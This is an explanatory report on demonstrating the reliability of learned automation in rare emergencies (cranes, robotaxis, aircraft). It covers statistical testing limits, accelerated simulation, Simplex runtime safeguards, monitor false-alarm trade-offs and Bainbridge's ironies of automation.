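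One landing with two capable pilots watching is weak evidence of the system's reliability, and it came long after US regulators first approved Autoland in 2020. Engineers had no records of real emergencies from which to learn this procedure, so they wrote it in advance and tested it in planned flights. But Autoland covers only one response. It would have been little use to Sullenberger, who had no engine power and no runway within safe reach.

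### Ports and ships

Some well-documented shipping accidents have involved programmed automation. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after it left Bermuda. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot followed those estimates. The crew didn't notice for about 34 hours, and US accident investigators criticised them for relying too much on the automation. The 2025 blackout on the *Gaschem Homer* in Brisbane also involved programmed automation.

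No public account of a learned system in a port or ship emergency seems to be as detailed as the one from San Francisco. One likely reason is that few of these systems have had enough control to cause an accident. Even in the fenced yards of automated container terminals, control is often programmed rather than learned. The fences also help by keeping out most of the pedestrians and ordinary traffic that robotaxis encounter.

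But the absence of reports does not show that learned systems handle port emergencies well. The terminals at the Port of Los Angeles stayed open through the storm that stopped Waymo's cars on 1 December. This is weak evidence about automation, because the report doesn't cover what automated equipment was running or how much people had to help it.

The details took some effort to get even in San Francisco, where passers-by filmed the stopped cars and state rules already defined what counted as a stop. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it three weeks later. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. Port terminals are closed to the public, so few outsiders would see a crane stop for ten minutes with a container in the air.

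## How much testing would show that an emergency is covered?

Suppose a terminal operator logs every emergency on its own cranes and finds that a learned system has handled all 20 (an invented number). A system that fails in one emergency out of ten would still have a 12% chance of producing that record, so 20 successes are too few to rule out that failure rate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails in an emergency. If the emergencies are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

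(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 successes and no failures, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 1% of the time. The true rate may be much lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of 300-trial runs would have no failures.

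In an invented example, a port has 50 cranes that each run 5,000 hours a year, with one emergency per 20,000 crane-hours. That makes 250,000 crane-hours and 12.5 emergencies a year. The exact formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

| Success rate to show | Emergencies needed with no failures | Emergencies needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 (2.3 years) | 46 (3.7 years) |
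| 95% | 59 (4.7 years) | 93 (7.4 years) |
| 99% | 299 (24 years) | 473 (38 years) |

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 emergencies without a failure.

The 12.5 emergencies are of all kinds combined, so the system might pass without ever facing a fire. If the port has five equally common kinds and wants to show 90% success for each, it needs 29 successes of each kind, which takes almost 12 years. Even then, the count leaves out kinds of emergency that nobody has recorded.

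The port could gather evidence faster by staging emergencies, for example by cutting the power to a crane 29 times in a few days with the load hanging over empty ground. But 29 similar power cuts on calm days would be weak evidence about a power cut in a storm, just as the perfect performance of Casner's pilots in drills they expected was weak evidence about how they would handle a surprise.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

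Car fleets collect experience much faster than cranes, but fatal crashes are also very rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

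Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. If the rate were only 5% lower, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Less serious outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

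Fleets have grown since then. At Kalra and Paddock's assumed pace, the 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's June recall would cover 275 million miles in about four months, but 11 billion miles would still take about 13 years. A single death would raise the miles required from 275 million to about 435 million. The result would be an average over all roads and weather, so a fleet could meet the target and still drive into floods.

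Aviation sets even stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a commonly quoted limit for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

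They asked how much a tester can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about how reliable the software is, then:

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. That would take about 114,000 years on one computer, or 114 years on 1,000 computers.

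Finding and fixing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures when that average reached 289 units of time, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054 units. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

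*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level but recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### A software update resets the count

The formulas assume that the system does not change during the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the new version for a long time without a failure.

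Strictly speaking, the count therefore restarts at zero after every update. If the hypothetical port updates its cranes twice a year, each version faces about six emergencies, so no version would reach 29 successes, even if it never failed. Six successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the version succeeds at least 61% of the time.

Starting from zero may be too strict if an update only changes the colour of a button. But retraining a learned model can change all its parameters at once, including those it uses in situations the new data did not cover. ABB repeatedly retrains its systems on data from terminals, which may well improve them but also makes old successes weaker evidence about the current version.

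Engineers can replay recordings of past emergencies to the new version and check what it would do. This works well for a camera model that only has to find people. For a system that controls the crane, engineers also need a simulator, because if the new version lowers the load earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

Waymo's update for closed freeway lanes, which similar incidents followed within months, shows why a fix needs its own test.

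### Making failures common on purpose

Simulation is much faster than waiting for real emergencies, but testers still need around 10 million plain random runs to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 with an error of about 10%. Accelerated testing makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated probability to account for the change.

In importance sampling, testers draw the conditions x for each run from a distribution q that contains more danger than the real distribution p. Each failure then counts by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one:

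estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong gust hits one lift in 1,000, and that a crane controller drops the load in 10% of those lifts but never drops it without a gust. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000. The testers simulate 1,000 lifts and put a gust in half of them, which produces about 50 failures. They weight each failure by the real gust rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Simulating lifts with gusts at their real rate would take about 500,000 lifts to produce 50 failures.

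The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the controller has a second weakness that the testers don't know about. Suppose it also drops the load whenever ice forms on the brakes, which happens in one lift in 10,000. The true failure rate is now about 0.0002. Since the testers only made gusts more common, there is a 90% chance that none of their 1,000 runs includes ice. They would then still estimate a rate of about 0.0001, half the true rate, and the 50 failures would make that estimate look reliable.

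Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical example with two separate regions of failure. If testers concentrate on one region, the estimate is too low, and the usual accuracy check is unlikely to reveal the problem. They instead train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, including some safe cases if necessary, and estimate the probability of everything inside it, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making conditions worse never turns a failure into a success. That isn't always true of a crane, since a weaker gust might swing the load into an obstacle that a stronger one would carry it past.

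### Getting closer to failure in steps

Subset simulation breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. To estimate how often a crane's load hits an obstacle, testers could do the following (the numbers are again invented):

1. Simulate 1,000 random lifts and measure how close the load came to an obstacle in each.
2. Keep the closest 100, which all came within, say, 3 metres.
3. Make small random changes to the wind and timing of those 100 lifts to produce 1,000 new ones, accepting only changes that keep the load within 3 metres. A mathematical rule for accepting changes keeps the mix of conditions realistic.
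4. Keep the closest 100 of the new lifts, and repeat until enough lifts end in a collision.

If each step keeps a tenth of the lifts and a tenth of the lifts in the fourth round end in a collision, the probability is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The testers needed 4,000 runs. With 4,000 plain random runs, they would most likely have had no collisions at all.

This method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. Distance works for collisions, but there is no obvious distance between choosing the right emergency procedure and choosing the wrong one. A poor measure can also lead the search away from a failure. In the 2013 crane incident, the danger came from restoring the hydraulic pressure. A search that kept only the lifts nearest to an obstacle might have discarded the lifts in which the pressure was restored.

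In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-made measure with one that a model learns from examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that failures and normal cases tend to lie in different regions. The new measure is the distance to the failure region, or the position along a line towards it.

One test of SCARCE estimated how often small random changes to an image would make a program misread a handwritten digit. Trying a million changes per image gave an average misreading rate of 0.403%, which served as the reference. Conventional subset simulation gave 0.964%, more than twice the reference rate. The five best versions of SCARCE gave 0.402% to 0.403%, and their average error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional method's.

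But an event with a probability of 0.4% isn't very rare, and plain simulation could estimate that probability with a relative error of about 10% in 25,000 runs. The experiment shows that a learned measure can be much more accurate than a badly chosen one, but it is weak evidence about events that happen once in a million cases. SCARCE also needs examples of failures to learn from, and a port may not have any for its rarest emergencies.

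Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's estimate of the failure probability is less than 20 times too high, at 95% confidence. They prove no similar limit for underestimates, which are more dangerous when someone is deciding whether a system is safe enough to use.

Testers can also use reinforcement learning to search for failures. A program controls the surroundings, such as the gusts around a crane or the other cars on a road, and earns a reward when the system fails. Dense reinforcement learning reduces the curse of rarity by leaving out the moments that don't affect whether a failure happens. Bai and colleagues used a version of it in the last step of their method, but only to predict danger, and they did not measure how much testing it could save. Testers still have to weight the results, as in importance sampling, because the program creates dangerous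 conditions more often than they occur in real operation.

### How often does each situation occur?

All of these estimates depend on how often the testers believe each situation occurs. In the first gust example, the controller failed in 10% of gusts. If gusts hit one lift in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the failure rate per lift is five times as high, even with the same simulator and controller. More simulator runs would not reveal that the assumed gust frequency was wrong. The testers would need better wind records, which may not exist for very rare conditions.

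SCARCE had a related problem when Wang and colleagues used it to estimate how often people could trick a language model into giving unsafe answers. A correction calculated for one kind of trick produced errors of about 42% on another. Recalculating it from examples of the new kind reduced the error to about 3%.

One response is to report a separate result for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for a model that finds people and vehicles in images from car cameras. They sorted the test images by weather and time of day, then estimated the model's success rate in each group as:

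(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% or 100% when there are only a few trials. For example, the test images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the model missed it. The formula gives 33% instead of 0%, and CUBICS marks the estimate as very uncertain.

These are the results for people:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found |
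|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on many people, but it doesn't show how poorly the model did in fog. The 25% is also uncertain, because that group had only 22 people. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates according to how common each situation was, they got 65.3% again, but with 21 times as much uncertainty by their measure. None of these figures measures how often the model makes dangerous mistakes, because a distant, half-hidden person counts the same as someone standing directly in front of the car.

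A port could use separate results like these to keep people off the quay in fog or to collect more foggy images, but getting them would take a lot of data. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 possible situations. If all were equally common, the invented port, with 12.5 emergencies a year, would have an emergency in each situation about once every 82 years. The result for each situation would then depend almost entirely on what the engineers assumed at the start. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy so that similar ones can share evidence. They also note that CUBICS cannot cover situations that nobody thought to list.

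### Thirty emergencies in three storms

The rule of three also assumes that emergencies are independent. Suppose the invented port has had 30 emergencies without a failure, but they all happened in three storms, ten in each. The cranes in each storm faced the same wind and rain, so the tenth success adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians use this formula for the effective number of independent cases:

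effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases and m is the number in each group. The correlation r is 0 if the outcomes within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With r = 0.5, the 30 emergencies count as about 5.5 independent ones, and the port could claim a success rate of at least 58%, instead of 90%. With r = 1, the port has three independent cases and can claim at least 37%.

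Engineers at a port with no failures cannot measure r from the port's own results, because every outcome is the same. They have to judge how much the emergencies had in common.

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals, which is useful evidence about how they cross junctions. But the whole day counts as a single failure when judging whether the remote staff can cope with a citywide outage. Simulated runs can be correlated too, because they all share any mistakes in the simulator.

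### What engineers knew before the test

The calculations so far use only the test results, but engineers usually have other reasons to trust a system, such as careful design, earlier products and laboratory tests. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, a researcher describes how he and his colleagues took such reasons into account when they revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem. Nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking many precautions first, so they asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence that people already had in the car.

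Bayesian inference combines earlier confidence with new results, but it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few could honestly do. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. For example, engineers might state only that they are 80% confident that the system fails in at most 1% of emergencies. The method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement.

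Let θ be the earlier confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher limit that the test has to support. In the worst case, a good system has a failure rate of exactly ε, and a bad one is only just above b, which makes it as hard as possible for the test to expose. After n successes and no failures, the confidence that the failure rate is at most b is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

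For the invented port, let ε be 1% and b be 10%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% success, it would need:

| Earlier confidence | Successes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 17 | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 8 | 8 months |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save years of waiting, but the port has to justify relying on it. Suppose a developer's last eight systems all met the same standard. If we start with no opinion about the developer's methods, the formula from CUBICS gives a 90% chance that the ninth will meet it too. Littlewood and Strigini use the same formula, but they warn that it only works if the new product is similar to the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software. Success with eight conventionally programmed cranes would therefore be a doubtful basis for confidence in a crane that learned from data.

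If the port should have started with 50% confidence, its eight successes would justify only 68%, not 95%. According to the mailing-list post, later work has extended the approach to cars that change or move to a different use, which could reduce the effect of a software update. Strong claims remain hard to prove, though, because the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme example, in which a tester runs software for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will last a million hours. To justify that claim, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

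## Can a simpler safeguard catch a learned system's mistakes?

No port can put a learned crane controller through enough emergencies to prove that it handles the rare ones. Engineers can instead add a much simpler backup system, which they can check by analysis and which takes over when the learned controller is about to cause harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can change the main controller without having to verify such a safeguard again. If a port retrained its crane controller, it would have to start counting that controller's successes again, but the evidence for the safeguard would remain valid. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a safeguard.

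The same kind of safeguard can take over from a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16, the system always uses this manoeuvre, whatever has happened to the pilot.

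### A simple controller behind a capable one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct.

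Machines are harder because there may be no way to check whether a command to a motor is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine would still be stable after carrying it out. On a crane, a Simplex design would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller outputs a command, such as a speed for the trolley.
2. A runtime monitor (a component that checks a system in operation and triggers a response when it crosses a limit) calculates where the trolley would be and how fast it would be moving if it followed the command for one more step.
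3. If the simple controller could still stop the trolley in time from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

The third step requires more than checking that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. For a trolley approaching a stopping limit, the state is recoverable if the remaining distance is at least:

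v²/2a + vt + m

Here v is the trolley's speed, a is the deceleration the simple controller can achieve, t is the time before the brakes act, and m is a margin for the swing of the load.

In an invented example, the trolley moves at its top speed of 4 metres per second, the simple controller can slow it by 0.5 m/s², and the brakes act after half a second. The trolley needs 16 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for the delay. If the load hangs straight on 25-metre ropes when braking starts, it can swing up to about 2.5 metres ahead of the trolley, so the engineers allow 3 metres. The simple controller must therefore take control 21 metres before the limit. If the trolley were moving at a steady 2 metres per second, the simple controller could wait until 8 metres before the limit. The learned controller can give terrible commands before the simple controller takes control without carrying the load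 past the limit.

The guarantee depends on the parts that must still work when the complex software fails. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it still works despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. In the invented example, if worn brakes reduced the deceleration to 0.4 m/s², the trolley would need 22 metres to stop, including the distance travelled during the delay, and would overrun the limit by a metre even without any swing.

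To be safe, engineers could assume much weaker brakes. With an assumed deceleration of 0.25 m/s² and the same margin, the simple controller would have to take control 37 metres before the limit, and the crane would spend much of its time moving slowly unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty. Simple switching rules are only as reliable as the engineers' estimate of what the backup can recover from, and a cautious estimate makes the safeguard intervene more than necessary.

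The backup can still be quite capable. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the main flight controller is new and complex, while the second uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the second can handle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and allows a backup that nobody has verified in advance. The monitor checks each plan from the backup before the machine relies on it. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, this provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

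### Three kinds of monitor

The trolley is an easy case, because a position sensor and a formula are enough to tell when to brake. To find out whether a worker is under the load, a safeguard may have to rely on the same kind of learned camera model that it is supposed to guard against. Engineers can then add monitors that look for signs that the model's output is unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds:

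- An operating domain monitor checks the conditions that engineers have specified, such as wind speed. It usually applies written rules to measurements from other sensors.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares each new input with the training data, for example by checking whether an image is unusually dark. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the model's internal values or its output, such as an object that disappears from one image to the next.

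*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives an example that shows why one kind of check is not enough. Suppose a car designed for Europe has a model that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may have included too few images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign that was in the data, because of the training settings its developers chose. Comparing that last sign with the training data would not reveal a problem.

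### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The operating domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within set limits for a landing. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness, and rejected extreme values. The model-scope monitor compared values from the model's last layer with the values that layer had produced when the model was right.

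Without monitors, the model made a mistake on 20.2% of the images. The table gives each result as a share of all images:

| Monitors | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

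Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the model's mistakes, with each monitor catching mostly different ones. But they also rejected nearly 40% of the images the model had got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability was still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

The safety gain also looks smaller if we count only the images the monitors accepted. The system kept about 59% of the images, and the model was wrong on 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% of all images. The operating domain monitor rejected about a fifth of all images, and the model was wrong on 22% of those. That is hardly more than its average, so rejecting the same number at random would have worked almost as well. The model-scope monitor worked better, since the model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

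The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. With the heaviest digital noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught every mistake, but only because it rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of the mistakes. With medium "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the unfamiliar-input monitor missed most of the mistakes because this blur hardly changed the properties the monitor measured.

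The experiment shows that adding monitors can reduce availability much faster than it removes mistakes. It does not rule out good monitoring, because the monitors were deliberately simple and the test used each image separately. A real landing system could compare many images in a row, which might let it ignore a single bad one.

### Letting the safeguard use learned information

Giving the safeguard more information can reduce unnecessary interventions. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, backs up a learned obstacle detector with a programmed one that uses laser distance measurements. Engineers can prove that the programmed detector finds any obstacle above a minimum height that depends on its distance. From this they calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the programmed detector has no lane information, so the car may brake hard for something harmless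 in the next lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass both ways between the learned system and the safeguard. If the learned system's plan would break a safety limit, the safeguard sends back the limit and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan fails the check too. The safeguard also uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

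Safety standards normally prohibit a safeguard from using learned outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the output comes from a function independent of the one being guarded, meaning that neither feeds information to the other, directly or indirectly. Lane detection meets this condition for a safeguard against missed obstacles, but a step that prepares images for the learned obstacle detector does not, because a fault there could mislead both the detector and its safeguard. The researchers also exclude functions that use the obstacle detector's results, such as a path planner, because these would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

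The guarantee applies when the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the safeguard may dismiss an obstacle that it wrongly places in another lane. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the chance that an obstacle-detector fault does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safeguard. If both functions are faulty, the chance of a system failure is:

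- without a safeguard: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, these chances are 60%, 20% and 36%.

The researchers ran each design ten times in a driving simulator, making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time without a safeguard and stopped every time with either one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulator where the learned system could plan again, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs.

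These results are promising, but they come from a small test in clear weather. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away. On a quay, where people walk about and containers swing, the second assumption would often be false. In the driving test, lane and obstacle detection met the formal condition for independence because neither used the other's output, but both came from one learned model with the same sensors. Thick smoke could still make both fail at once, and this common-cause failure is the case in which the new design is riskier.

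### When almost every alarm is false

About 99% of alarms were false in the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor with a tenth of that rate would do no better if emergencies were also ten times rarer. Suppose there is one emergency in 100,000 lifts, and a monitor detects 99% of emergencies but also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary lifts (all invented numbers). In 100,000 lifts, it produces on average:

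- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only about 1% of alarms are real. A terminal that makes 200,000 lifts a year would have two emergencies and about 200 false alarms, or nearly four a week.

People may stop using a safeguard that intervenes unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during a study for Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false manoeuvre would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore needed to know how late it could act. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Lift doors can have a much more sensitive safeguard, because reopening them unnecessarily does little harm.

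A second check can also remove many false alarms. Suppose the crane stops only if another monitor agrees, and that monitor detects 99% of emergencies and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. In 100,000 lifts, there would be on average about one false stop and 0.98 stops for real emergencies, so about half of the stops would be justified. But the pair would miss about 2% of emergencies instead of 1%. The calculation assumes the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

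Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set measurable targets for such monitors, stating the false-alarm rate they will accept at a particular detection rate. A monitor that stopped every lift would meet a target that specified only 99% detection.

### How likely must an emergency be before the crane stops?

Whether 200 false stops a year are too many depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability of an emergency, S the cost of an unnecessary stop and M the cost of missing an emergency. If stopping prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

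- stop: (1 − p) × S
- continue: p × M

Stopping is cheaper when:

pM > (1 − p)S

p > S / (S + M)

If an unnecessary stop costs 500 dollars and a missed emergency costs 10 million dollars (again, invented figures), the crane should stop when the chance of an emergency is higher than 500/10,000,500, or about one in 20,000.

In the example above, the chance of an emergency in any lift is 0.001%, which is below the threshold, so the crane should normally keep working. After an alarm, the chance is about 1%, or 200 times the threshold, so the crane should stop at every alarm even though 99% of them are false. Over 100,000 lifts, the false stops would cost about $50,000, while stops for real emergencies would prevent an average of $9.9 million of harm.

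The decision here does not depend on an exact price for an injury or death, though some people will object to setting one at all. If the missed emergency cost 1 million dollars instead of 10 million, the threshold would be 0.05%, and an alarm would still justify a stop. The probability matters more than the price. If the camera model from the smoke example were 99.995% confident that the area under the load was clear, the crane would be right at the threshold, even if someone was standing there.

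Stopping can also cost much more than lost time. Suppose that in strong wind an unnecessary stop has a 2% chance of causing an accident that also costs 10 million dollars. The average cost of stopping rises from 500 to 200,500 dollars, and the threshold rises from 0.005% to about 2%, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time would no longer justify stopping.

### When stopping is dangerous

Unlike a crane, an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its safeguard can instead aim for a safe circling path, which gives people time to solve the problem. But circling takes fuel and working engines, and Sullenberger had no engine power. An aircraft about to touch down also cannot start circling immediately. If monitors reject its runway images at that point, it would need a procedure for abandoning the landing and climbing away, and a source of position information other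 than those images.

A ship that shuts down its engine in a narrow channel keeps moving. As it slows, less water flows past the rudder and the ship becomes harder to steer, so wind or current can push it aground or into another ship's path. A better procedure might be to keep enough speed to steer, warn nearby ships and head for a place where the ship can anchor or meet a tug. If the ship has lost power, the procedure has to rely on equipment that still works, such as the anchor.

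At a road junction, the danger is often to people outside the vehicle. One robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic signal may be harmless, but the robotaxis that waited during the San Francisco blackout got in the way of emergency crews. A car that is unsure whether to enter a junction could wait where a fire engine can get past. A car already in the junction may need to finish crossing, after checking that nobody is underneath it, as someone was in the Cruise accident. A fleet also needs a limit on how many cars can wait in the same area. A car could also ask a person for help, but that only works if someone is available in time.

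The safeguard needs its own emergency procedure for each of these cases, and engineers also have to specify when it must not act. Auto GCAS's purpose is to prevent collisions, but that requirement ranked third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

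Two simultaneous dangers can also require different responses. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. One kind of safeguard deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might avoid the ground but enter the forbidden area. Another accounts for both together and may find a better response, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Engineers face the same choice with a crane if the wind rises while a worker is under the load. A safeguard that only enforces the trolley's stopping limit could halt the container above the worker.

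Finally, the procedure must specify when the learned controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the danger seems to have passed, the crane may switch rapidly between the two controllers and jerk the load. A latched safeguard keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval. The 2013 crane incident shows why that condition matters. For a similar crane, the procedure could require the crew to secure the load before anyone restores the hydraulic pressure. Engineers could practise the sequence with an empty spreader on a quiet night, then repeat it with a test load and in stronger wind.

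## Can people at a distance be the backup?

A crane that stays stopped until an operator approves a restart, or a car that signals for help at a junction, depends on somebody who can understand the situation and respond in time. That person used to sit in the cab and handle the machine all day, whereas a remote operator may oversee many machines from an office and touch the controls only when something has gone wrong.

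### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists recognised this problem long before robotaxis. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers who want to remove unreliable human operators still leave them the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and automation also takes away the everyday work that prepared operators for them.

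Operators can lose their manual skill. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of watching an automatic controller, a former expert may perform like a novice. A crane operator in this position could make a swinging load swing more. Operators also take over mostly when something is already wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

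Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. She also noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do.

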